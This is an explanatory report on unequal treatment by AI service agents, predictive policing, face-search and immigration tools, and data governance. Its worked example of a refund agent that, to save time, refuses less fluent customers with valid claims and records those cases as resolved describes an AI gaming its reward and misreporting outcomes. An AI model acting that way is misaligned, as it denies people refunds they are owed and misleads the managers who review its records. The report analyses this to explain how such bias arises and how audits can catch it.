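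Agents may also transfer some callers to a person more often than others. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested voice agents with simulated callers and found that they transferred 7.6% of angry calls and 4.1% of calm ones. None of the callers asked for a person, and none of the tasks required one. The test does not explain why, but training an agent on satisfaction scores could produce the same pattern if angry callers leave the worst ratings.

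Voice systems may fail to respond to distress that a caller does not put into words. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou found that four leading systems acted on what callers said and ignored how they said it, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*. All four ended calls with people who were crying but insisted that nothing was wrong.

British researchers have suggested that public services transfer callers sooner when the system cannot understand them, instead of asking them to repeat themselves, according to Government Transformation's *New research tackles accent bias in public service AI*. This would help only if the agent can detect that it has not understood, because an agent that mishears a name with high confidence will continue the call without transferring it.

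### Agents already in use

Few studies have directly tested deployed service agents. In one, Harvey and colleagues sent Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, questions in several dialects of English and judged the quality of its answers. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in less prestigious dialects, and typing errors made the difference larger. Outsiders can repeat the test because it requires no access to the company's systems.

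Other evidence is anecdotal. Derby City Council in England answers calls with an assistant called Darcie, which repeatedly misunderstood a local radio presenter with a strong Derbyshire accent, according to the BBC's *Council AI helper struggling to grasp local dialect*. Hello Rayo's *AI used to fill 100 vacant jobs* reported that councillors also passed on complaints from residents who struggled to get through.

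Derby City Council reported better figures in *Council's digital helpers mark three years of success*. It said that Darcie answers 54% of cases without staff and that 77% of residents who leave feedback on the council's website are positive. Residents who hung up because Darcie could not understand them are probably underrepresented in that feedback, which is another case of selective labels.

### The customer who argues well

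Priest's systems decided each complaint once and gained nothing if the customer gave up. An agent in a real company may have a different incentive. A shop might, for example, reward its agent for resolving complaints quickly and count a complaint as resolved when the conversation closes, even if the customer gave up.

Checking a complaint and paying a refund takes the agent 6 minutes. Refusing takes 2 minutes, but if the customer argues, the agent spends another 12 minutes and ends up paying. Fluent writers argue 60% of the time and less fluent writers 20%. Refusing a fluent writer therefore takes an average of 9.2 minutes (2 + 0.6 × 12), so the agent saves time by paying at once. Refusing a less fluent writer takes an average of 4.4 minutes (2 + 0.2 × 12), so the agent saves time by refusing. In the table, customers with good claims are assumed to be no more likely to argue than others.

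| | Fluent writers | Less fluent writers |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Deserve a refund under the shop's policy | 700 | 700 |
| Receive a refund | 1,000 | 200 |
| Deserve a refund but don't receive one | 0 | 560 |
| Average time per complaint | 6 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Recorded as resolved | 100% | 100% |

A manager who looked only at the last two rows might conclude that less fluent customers were getting the better service.

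The bias comes from the agent's goal, because its reward doesn't depend on whether a customer deserves the refund. Its data about who argues are correct, and more transcripts from less fluent customers would only strengthen its prediction that most of them give up. The agent refuses any group in which fewer than a third of people argue, so if 35% of one group and 31% of another argued, it would still approve everyone in the first and refuse everyone in the second.

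The goal then damages the shop's records, which now contain 800 complaints from less fluent customers marked "resolved" without payment. If the next agent trains on these records or retrieves them as past cases, it may learn that such complaints deserve no payment. The shop has to change the goal to reward correct decisions, and it also has to correct the records, because nobody has noted which of the 800 decisions were wrong.

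This agent refuses people before they have had a chance to argue, because of how others who write like them behaved. That weakens the argument that it only responds to how customers behave, as any negotiator does. Fluency is not a protected characteristic, but it can be a proxy for national origin, age or disability.

A paired audit would catch this agent, since the same complaint written in two styles would get different answers. It could miss an agent that refuses everyone at first and then refunds whoever argues. That agent gives both groups the same first answer, but 600 fluent writers and 200 others get refunds. To detect this, testers would have to continue each conversation to the end, with some customers who persist and some who give up.

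The most useful record would show whether each conversation ended with the customer confirming that the problem was solved, no longer replying, or still objecting when the agent closed the case. The shop could also track who contacts it again about the same problem. A person could then check a random sample of unpaid complaints against the refund policy. In this example, a sample of 50 from the less fluent group would contain about 35 people who should have been paid.

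### Responsibility for wrong advice

A company cannot necessarily avoid liability by blaming its agent. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

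In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled largely in Moffatt's favour. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the company was responsible for everything on its website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

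This case was about negligent misrepresentation, not discrimination. Nobody alleged that the chatbot gave other customers better advice. The decision did not establish why the chatbot was wrong, though an outdated policy page can cause the same kind of error.

The ruling still matters for unequal service because it makes the company responsible for the accuracy of the advice. But that duty is hard for a customer to enforce. Moffatt kept a screenshot, exchanged emails with the airline for months, argued the case without a lawyer and won 15 months after the flight. The customers whom the shop's agent learned to refuse are probably the least likely to do the same.

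### Comparison with human staff

A company might defend its agent by arguing that human staff also treat customers unequally. An agent is at least easier to test. Priest could test the same 1,000 complaints in 72,000 versions, which would be impractical with call-centre staff, who would also soon notice the repetition. But this helps only if someone runs suitable tests. Results from simulated customers can differ from how real people fare, and a test that covers only first replies can miss that an agent gives in when customers persist.

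It is still unclear whether agents treat customers more equally than staff do. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that age, gender and religion affected models more strongly and more systematically than human participants. For example, some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants. But the people in that study were not service staff doing their usual work. A fair comparison would give the same complaints to a company's agent and its staff, and none of the tests described here did so.

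Companies should also be careful about how they score staff when comparing them with an AI agent. Some use language models to rate recorded calls, and *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) warns that a customer's status or tone can unfairly change an employee's rating. If the agent passes the angriest callers to staff, such ratings could make it look better than the people it replaces.

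## Policing

People cannot switch police forces the way an unhappy customer may be able to switch companies. Many offences also enter police records only because an officer was there to notice them. Lenders' data mostly lack this weakness, because a borrower repays or defaults whether or not the lender is watching.

### What police records measure

An arrest record shows that an officer was present, noticed something and decided to act. A stop record shows less, because the person stopped may have done nothing wrong. An algorithm trained on such records learns partly where officers go and how readily they search people there, as in the earlier example of two districts with equal crime.

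Records of crimes that victims report depend less on patrols. Someone whose car is stolen will usually call the police even if officers rarely visit her street. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) estimates that victims and witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and that officers on the scene report about 6%. These shares vary by offence. For example, drug possession records come almost entirely from police work, because hardly anyone reports their own possession.

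Reports from the public have gaps too. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a survey in which Americans had reported 63% of robberies to the police, but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Officers also decide which complaints to record, and have sometimes discouraged victims from filing them to keep the figures for serious crime down.

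### Four different tasks

| Task | Question | Example | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting places | Where is crime likely today? | PredPol | Type, place and time of past crimes |
| Predicting persons | Who is likely to be involved in crime? | Chicago's "heat list" | Arrests and locations |
| Identifying suspects | Who is in this picture? | Face search | Custody photos or pictures from the internet |
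| Drafting reports | What happened at this incident? | Mark43's ReportAI | Body-camera footage |

A wrong prediction about a person can affect him for much longer than a wrong prediction about a place, which sends a patrol to the wrong street for a day. In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record, to warn him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the heat list.

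None of these four tasks requires an agent. The software produces a map, a list, some photographs or a draft, and a person decides what to do next. An agent could combine the tasks, for example by searching for a face, retrieving earlier reports on the suspect and drafting a warrant request. An error in one step would then carry into the next without anyone checking it.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

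Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what a place-prediction algorithm would do with drug records from Oakland, California. They used the algorithm published by PredPol, which comes from earthquake research. It divides a city into squares and treats each crime as something that may set off others nearby, like aftershocks. In simplified form, the forecast for a square is

baseline rate + the sum, over past crimes there, of *θω*e^(−*ωt*).

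Here *t* is the number of days since the crime, *θ* is the number of further crimes that one crime sets off on average, and *ω* is how fast the effect fades. With *θ* = 0.2 and *ω* = 0.1, a crime adds 0.02 to the daily forecast at first and half as much a week later. If the records are arrests, each arrest raises the forecast for its square, which makes another patrol there more likely.

Lum and Isaac compared the police records with an estimate of where drug users lived, which they built from a national health survey and a simulated population of the city. Drug arrests in 2010 clustered in two mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as other areas. Estimated drug use was spread much more evenly. The researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and found that it would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents,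 although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

The researchers then simulated a feedback loop. Wherever the algorithm sent officers, they increased the observed crimes by 20% and added the extra crimes to the next day's data. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted squares and those for the rest of the city kept growing. The simulation shows that the loop can arise in a commercial algorithm, but it doesn't measure how strong the loop is in a real city, because the researchers chose the 20% themselves.

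The comparison with drug use also assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as HRDAG's summary of the study, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), states. Dealing may be concentrated on certain streets even if use is not, but it would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

PredPol has argued that its software cannot violate civil rights in this way because it uses no data on race, as The Markup (2021) reported. The Oakland test used no data on race either, but location was enough to produce biased results.

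### An experiment in Los Angeles

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested this kind of algorithm with real patrols. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, officers received a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and visited them when they had time. The algorithm drew the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst drew them on the others. Officers did not know which map they had. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used reports of those crimes, not arrests.

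Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, later compared arrests on the two kinds of day. The table adds up their counts for the three divisions, with one division's counts adjusted for an unequal number of days.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black, Latino, white shares | 41%, 45%, 14% | 41%, 46%, 13% |
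| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black, Latino, white shares | 49%, 40%, 12% | 56%, 34%, 10% |

They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests, across the divisions or inside the boxes. The result for whole divisions is precise, but they could hardly have found a difference at that level because only 3% to 6% of arrests took place inside the boxes. Even a 10-point change there would have moved the overall shares by well under a point.

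The result for the boxes is more relevant but much less certain. In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, Black people made up 70% of arrests inside the boxes with the analyst's map and 76% with the algorithm's. There were so few arrests that the true change could be anything from a 4-point fall to a 17-point rise. The experiment found no evidence that the algorithm made arrests more racially unequal, but it was too small to rule that out.

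Arrests inside the boxes also roughly doubled, and those of Black people rose from 82 to 182. Brantingham and colleagues explain that the algorithm's boxes contained two to three times as much reported crime. Arrests per crime were lower in one division and about the same in the other two. Total arrests did not rise, so the algorithm seems to have concentrated arrests in certain places. That may be reasonable policing, but the number of arrests matters to people living inside a box, as well as the racial percentages.

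Arrests made up only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public, and the researchers had too little data to tell whether stops and searches had changed. Akpinar and colleagues also point out that the researchers had ties to PredPol. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but not enough by itself to reject the counts.

### Why the two results are compatible

The Oakland study used drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves, while the Los Angeles experiment used property crimes, which victims mostly report. Patrols tend to affect these two records in opposite ways. More officers on a street will find more drugs, so the forecast goes up. If the same officers deter burglars, residents report fewer burglaries, so the forecast goes down and the patrol moves elsewhere. PredPol has said that it does not use drug offences or arrests in its predictions,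 so the Oakland result is a warning about a use of the algorithm that the company says it avoids.

The studies also used different baselines. Lum and Isaac compared the algorithm's targets with estimated drug use, while Brantingham and colleagues compared the algorithm with human analysts. Suppose a district has half of a city's crime, but the analyst and the algorithm both send it 60% of the patrols. An experiment like the one in Los Angeles would show no difference between them, while a comparison with true crime would show that both sent the district more than its share. The Los Angeles result could therefore occur even if the algorithm fully reproduced the analysts' bias. Brantingham and colleagues accept that their study cannot show whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

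The Los Angeles design would have missed two further effects. First, an officer who believes that a street is dangerous may treat the people on it with more suspicion. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* raises the similar possibility that a high forecast itself affects how much crime officers detect. Officers in Los Angeles received boxes every day, so any such effect was present under both maps. Second, a slow feedback loop would be hard to see, because the two kinds of day alternated within the same division, and whatever officers added to the records one day was available to both the algorithm and the analyst the next.

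### When victims report unequally

Using only victims' reports avoids the loop described by the urn model of patrols, but it does not make the data fair. Akpinar and colleagues showed this with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. In a survey of about 10,000 residents, the share of crime victims who said they had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts.

The difference in reporting rates is enough to reverse the apparent ranking of two districts. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims in half a year and 13% of victims reported it, so the police would hear from about 2.3% of residents. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of them reported it, so the police would hear from about 3.6%. Kennedy would therefore appear to have about one and a half times as much crime per person as Usaquén, although it actually had less.

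The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes. Each day the model picked the 50 squares it rated worst, each one kilometre across. It picked 20.4% as many squares as it should have in Usaquén and 126.1% as many in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it. The simulation includes no police officers, so the error comes entirely from who calls the police. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crimes, had the same problem.

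An obvious correction is to divide each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This brought the number of selected squares close to the right level in most districts, but it often selected the wrong squares, because reporting also varies within a district and chance affects which crimes go unreported. In Usaquén the correction raised the forecast too much, so squares there qualified with too little crime. Fixing this would take a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas.

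Such errors could send too few police to minority neighbourhoods as easily as too many. If people who distrust the police report less crime, their neighbourhood looks safer than it is, and victims there get less protection. Minority victims do not necessarily report less, however. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported assaults more often when both victim and offender were Black (44%) than in other racial combinations (25% to 33%).

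### The case for predicting places

Crime is concentrated in a few places, and hot-spot policing, which sends patrols to those places, is among the police strategies best supported by evidence. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) argues that place prediction, in its most disciplined and transparent forms, is a natural extension of hot-spot policing. Police have to decide where to patrol anyway, and a published formula is easier to check than an officer's hunch.

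An experiment in Pittsburgh supports the argument. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) focused its predictions on serious violent crime, because reports of it depend less on whether police are nearby. According to a summary by Akpinar and colleagues, serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones, with no sign that it moved to nearby streets. Officers made four arrests in 20,000 patrols. If patrols can prevent crime with so few arrests, forecasting where crime will occur need not put more people in custody or create many new arrest records.

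The evidence for prediction is weaker than the evidence for patrolling hot spots. An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime. In Los Angeles, patrols using the algorithm's map were associated with a 7.4% drop in crime and patrols using the analyst's map with a 3.5% drop, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. In Pittsburgh, a moving average captured more crime on average than more elaborate models, including the type PredPol uses. A police force could probably get most of the benefit of prediction from a simple count of serious crimes reported by the public, and errors in the count would be easier to find.

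### Driving and spending patterns

The US Border Patrol uses predictions to choose which drivers to stop. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) described a network of cameras that reads licence plates across the country. An algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents review the flagged vehicles and may ask local police to stop one, and the officers then find a traffic offence to justify the stop.

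In February 2025, at the Border Patrol's request, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped a truck driver for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. He worked for a company that carries parcels from immigrant communities to families in Mexico. The officers found no contraband, but they arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor said the money came from customers who were used to paying in cash. Prosecutors never charged him. His route and his cash were normal for his trade, and both are more common among people with family in Mexico.

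Even a very accurate algorithm would mostly flag innocent drivers, because smugglers are rare. Suppose 100 of every million vehicles carry contraband, and the algorithm flags 90 of those and only 0.1% of the rest. About 1,000 of the 1,090 flagged vehicles, or 92%, would have no contraband. If ordinary trips to the border make one community's members three times as likely to be falsely flagged, they are needlessly searched three times as often. The real success rate is unknown. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme had an 85% success rate once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official knew of no success based on plate patterns alone. A sheriff's deputy who had searched a businessman's car and found nothing said this happens "nine times out of 10".

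The flagging system is a predictor rather than an agent, because it passes unusual patterns to people for inspection. Tau and Burke documented searches of innocent people, but nobody has published the rates of stops or false flags by race or national origin, so discrimination is a well-founded fear that remains unproven. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, notes that little is known about which movements count as suspicious or what algorithms the Border Patrol uses. If officers write down "speeding" as the reason for a stop prompted by a federal tip, the records also become misleading, and anyone who later analyses them will overestimate how many stops were for speeding.

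404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, published in September 2026, revealed that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass names to local police. In a Montana case described in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, an analyst searched databases, saw financial patterns that he associated with drug trafficking, and looked at the driver's previous arrest. It is unclear how much software contributed to his analysis. Using an old arrest this way matters whether a person or software does it. The Kingsville driver now has an arrest too, and if it stays in a database, it could help to justify stopping him again.

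### Address scores in immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains and deports people, uses a tool called ELITE from the software company Palantir. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026 that the tool maps possible targets, opens a file on each person and scores how likely the person is to be at the listed address. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department. Officers can also draw a boundary around a neighbourhood and see everyone of interest inside it. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* described how this helps the agency find areas with many targets and wait there for people to come outside.

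According to *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* (ELITE), an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory of its AI systems, the language model only extracts addresses from documents such as criminal records and warrants, and officers review the results. ELITE is therefore not an agent, and the score appears to come from another part of the software.

The department exempted ELITE from the safeguards for high-impact AI on the ground that its output is not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people. An ICE officer's testimony makes that hard to accept. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) quotes the officer, who compared the tool to Google Maps and said that a raid under court review had started from an ELITE lead. He did not know what data lay behind it.

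No published figures show whether the scores are equally accurate for different groups. The inventory lists no demographic variables, but an address can be a proxy for national origin. There is also reason to expect uneven errors. The tool may more easily find someone who has recently used a public health programme than someone who has avoided the government, because the first person probably has a more recent address on file. A model can also correctly copy an address from a five-year-old warrant and send officers to the family that lives there now. In January 2026 the homeland security secretary said that officers on an operation may ask people near a target to prove who they are, so someone can be questioned just for living near a cluster of dots on the map.

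### Arrests on wrong face matches

The evidence of unequal error is strongest for face search, in which software compares a picture of an unknown suspect with a large collection of photographs. This software is a matching tool, not an agent. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports tests of the software that British police use to search their national database. Scientists submitted pictures of people who were not in a test collection of about 180,000 images and counted how often the software returned a match anyway.

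| Person in the submitted picture | Searches with a false match, lower threshold |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The figure for white people corresponds to one or two false matches at most, so the exact ratio between groups means little, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. At a higher threshold, which requires a closer resemblance, the software made no false matches for any group but missed more true ones. It found 98% of Asian people who were in the collection, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

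A police force can therefore choose a setting that removes this inequality in false matches, at least in the test. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reported that forces successfully argued against a measure to address the bias because it gave them fewer potential suspects. The real database holds more than 19 million photographs, about 100 times as many as the test collection. A larger database is more likely to contain a lookalike, so false matches at any given threshold are probably more common in practice.

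Someone in the database who resembles the suspect is at risk of a wrong match. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 people in the United States known to have been arrested after a wrong match, most of them Black. That pattern fits the test results but does not prove that the software caused the disparity. Police may also run more searches for Black suspects, or hold more photographs of Black people. The list covers only cases that became public, and some of the people on it are white. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the best algorithms now show very small differences between groups.

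Better software would not fix how police use a match. In at least seven of the 14 cases, they put the matched person's photograph in a line-up. The software had picked that person out of thousands because they resembled the suspect, and the others in the line-up resembled the suspect less, so the witness chose the same face. The witness's choice therefore added little to the software's match, although police appeared to have two separate pieces of evidence. The chains of agents that grew more certain without new information made the same mistake.

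People who pass on a match can also leave out that it came from software. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified her. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent over five months in jail in 2025 for fraud in North Dakota, another state she had never visited. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, observes that an ordinary investigation would easily have found her alibi.

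ICE officers also scan faces in the street with an app called Mobile Fortify. ICE had not finished assessing the app's impact or set up a way to appeal a result when the department published its inventory in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Laperruque cites Bennie Thompson, a senior member of Congress, who said ICE officials had told his committee that an apparent match is "definitive" and that an officer may disregard a birth certificate. If so, the people the software misidentifies most often also have the least chance to correct the error.

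### Reports that AI drafts

Police departments increasingly use AI to draft reports. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes legislatures and departments still working out the rules. Mark43's ReportAI, for example, uses a transcript of an officer's body-camera footage. A tool that only turns a transcript into a draft is not an agent, but it would be one if it also looked up earlier reports and updated the database.

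Little direct evidence exists on whether such drafts are biased. The concern is based on the racial gap in speech recognition and the dialect prejudice in language models, both described earlier. Nobody has yet shown how often either problem changes a report that an officer has read and signed.

A mistake in a police report matters more than one in most documents because other people and systems rely on the report later. Suppose an officer stops a man who says he is "fixing to leave", but the transcript has "fighting to leave". An AI tool drafts a report from the transcript and describes him as combative. The officer, who has four more reports to finish, signs it without correcting the error. A year later, another AI tool summarizes the man's file as "has resisted police". The next officer to meet him expects trouble, calls for backup and handcuffs him at once. He objects, and the new report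 describes him as combative, this time accurately. A model that predicts violence would then have two consistent records as input, even though the first was wrong and helped cause the second.

Small differences in error rates can build up over many reports. Suppose the tool wrongly adds a sign of aggression to 1% of reports about group A and 2% of those about group B. After five reports each, about 5% of people in group A and 10% in group B have at least one false entry. If police stop group B twice as often, so that its members have ten reports each, the figure for group B rises to 18%, nearly four times that for group A.

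Government agencies already give decision-makers AI-written text. In DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a language model writes a short summary of each tip from the public, which analysts read before the details. If a neighbour writes that she thinks a family "might not be legal" and the summary describes them as "suspected illegal residents", the analyst starts with a stronger claim than the neighbour made.

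### What the European Union bans

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling (the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone) or on assessing personality traits and characteristics. Under the Act's preamble, characteristics such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car should not be enough for such a prediction. The reasoning is that people should be judged on what they have done.

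The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. The Act also exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A list like Chicago's comes close to what the Act forbids. But a police force could argue that a list that uses arrest records isn't based solely on profiling, and a court would have to decide whether an arrest that led to no charge is evidence of criminal activity or only a record of what the police did.

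Most of the systems described here would fall outside the ban even if European police used them. A map of likely burglaries would fall outside it because the map predicts places, unless officers used a district's score to score its residents. Police use face search to try to identify who committed a past offence, and the Act covers that under separate rules. ELITE estimates where someone lives, and a drafting tool makes no predictions about people. A system that flagged drivers as likely smugglers from their travel patterns alone would be a harder case, because the preamble allows customs authorities to use known trafficking routes to predict where illicit goods are.

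Some systems that fall outside the ban count as high-risk under the Act and must meet its rules on data quality. The ban does not depend on whether a system is biased. It would forbid an unbiased forecast of who will offend if that forecast were based on profiling alone, but it permits a crime map that sends patrols to the wrong districts because some victims never call the police.

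## What data governance can and cannot guarantee

Data governance is the rules and procedures for choosing, documenting, correcting, updating and deleting the data a system uses. The EU's AI Act includes data-quality rules of this kind for high-risk systems, but a company can also adopt such measures voluntarily. It can document where data came from, check whom the data represent, remove protected characteristics, correct wrong labels, set expiry dates, log what an AI agent retrieves and control what the agent writes to memory. Each measure can guarantee something about the data, but a decision can still be unfair even if the company carries out the measure perfectly.

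### Origin and coverage

Documenting the origin of data means recording who collected each dataset, when and why. With complete records, a lender can trace any entry back to its source. If a credit bureau admits that it mixed up 300 files, the lender can find and review every decision that relied on them.

The record can also accurately describe an unfair source. Suppose a lender notes that its training data consist of loan officers' decisions from 2015 to 2020, and lists the officers and the policy they followed. If those officers required stronger finances from applicants in group B, the model will learn to do the same. In the Earnest case, which involved a similar allegation, a reviewer could have used such a record to decide where to look, but it would not have changed any applicant's score.

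A lender checks representativeness by comparing the people in its data with the people who apply. At best, this check can establish that every group makes up the right share of the data and has enough cases to keep random error small. The comparison has to cover combinations of traits. A sample of 500 women under 50 and 500 men over 50 may have the right shares of women and of people over 50, but it contains no women over 50.

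A sample that matches the applicant population on every combination of characteristics can still lead to a bad rule. Suppose that 100 past borrowers had a gap in their employment, 90 from group A and 10 from group B, the same proportions as among applicants. In group A, a gap usually meant that someone had lost a job, and 54 of the 90 repaid. In group B, it usually meant seasonal work, and 9 of the 10 repaid. Overall, 63% repaid, so an agent that requires an 80% repayment rate refuses everyone with a gap, including people in group B who are very likely to repay. More data in the same proportions would give about the same overall rate. To distinguish between these applicants, the lender needs to know why they were out of work.

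### Removing race

If a lender deletes race from its files, two applications that differed only in race become identical, which rules out the simplest kind of disparate treatment. GPT-4 Turbo's extra charge for Black borrowers nearly vanished when researchers withheld race. But race can still influence decisions if another fact in the files predicts it.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. They are equally creditworthy and live in two neighbourhoods, North and South. The lender's officers used to approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B in both neighbourhoods.

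| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Group A approved by officers | 640 | 160 |
| Group B applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Group B approved by officers | 120 | 480 |
| Approval rate for the neighbourhood | 76% | 64% |

The lender deletes race and trains a model on these decisions. Neighbourhood did not affect the officers' decisions, but the model learns higher approval rates for North because more of group A live there. If it approves people at the rates in the last row, 73.6% of group A (0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 64%) and 66.4% of group B get loans, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 7.2.

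If the agent instead approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 70%, it approves everyone in North and nobody in South, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap is now 60 points, three times what it was under the officers, even though the system has no record of anyone's race.

Deleting neighbourhood as well would solve the problem in this example, but a real file contains many weaker clues, such as names, colleges and employers. If these together identified people's groups correctly 95% of the time, approving people at the learned rates would leave a gap of 16.2 points instead of 7.2.

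Keeping race in the training data can work better than deleting it. A model trained on both race and neighbourhood can learn that race made a 20-point difference to the officers' decisions and neighbourhood made none. The lender can then have the model treat every applicant as half A and half B, which gives everyone a 70% chance. But American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, with mortgages the main exception. It is also unsettled whether this method would be disparate treatment. A lender that rents a language model usually can't retrain it this way. A lender with no information about race can't calculate approval rates by group, so it might never notice the 60-point gap.

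An agent can also reintroduce data that the lender removed. The application form may have no field for nationality, but an agent that opens a passport scan to confirm a date of birth also gets the applicant's nationality. Sexton (2026) reported in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* that American bank examiners have started to ask whether AI tools can access data not intended for them.

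### Correct labels and expiry dates

Correcting labels can guarantee that each recorded outcome matches what happened, but it can't supply outcomes for people whom the lender refused or the police never searched. Suppose officers search 1,000 people in one district and 100 in another, and 5% of people in both carry drugs. After the police delete every mistaken arrest, they have 50 correct records from the first district and 5 from the second, and a model trained on those records will rate the first district as far worse.

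An expiry date guarantees that no decision uses a record older than the limit, but the same limit can affect people very differently. With a three-year limit, a man with 12 credit accounts might lose the four oldest and still have eight, while a woman who repaid her only loan four years ago would lose all her evidence that she repays. If group B has more people with few credit records, the limit hurts group B more.

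Recent records can also be wrong. In the earlier example of lenders that update credit files once a year, people who had paid their debts still appeared to owe money, even though every entry would have met a one-year age limit. For policy manuals, a lender would do better to remove the old version on the day the rule changes than to wait for it to reach an age limit. Deleting a record from a database also doesn't undo what a model learned from it.

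### Logs and memory controls

A complete log of what an agent retrieved lets a reviewer see which documents went into a decision, remove one of them and run the decision again.

One rerun proves little, because language models can answer differently each time. Suppose an agent approves a borderline request half the time, whether or not it has a certain document. If it refused the customer the first time, it has a 50% chance of approving her on a rerun without the document, and the reviewer may wrongly blame the document. The reviewer would need many reruns with and without the document to separate its effect from chance.

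Even with a complete log, a reviewer may find nothing wrong in any single case. For example, a refund agent might retrieve three past cases for each request. If the customer writes fluently, two of the three are typically approvals, compared with only one for other customers. Each set looks ordinary, so a reviewer can see the pattern only by comparing the logs of many customers, and only if the reviewer knows or can estimate which group each customer belongs to.

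The strictest control on memory is to let an agent save only approved kinds of facts, each with a source and a date. If the check works, the agent never saves a loan officer's complaint about people from Eastfield. Tagging a suspect memory is weaker because the agent still keeps it.

Factual records can also pass on bias. The hiring agent described earlier picked up gender preferences from past shortlists, which contained no prejudiced remarks for a filter to block. A control on an agent's memory won't stop it from writing the same things in customer files it can edit.

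### The training data of a purchased model

A lender can apply these measures to its own records, but rarely to the data behind a model it buys. Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, told Sexton's publication that lenders should ask vendors what data they trained on and how the system reaches its results. A vendor may not answer fully, because its choice of data is a trade secret and publishing it could invite lawsuits over copyright or privacy.

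A lender often buys its agent from a software firm that rents the underlying model from an AI company. The lender has a contract only with the software firm, which has probably never seen the model's training data. Models that anyone can download don't necessarily solve this, because developers often publish the finished model without the text it was trained on.

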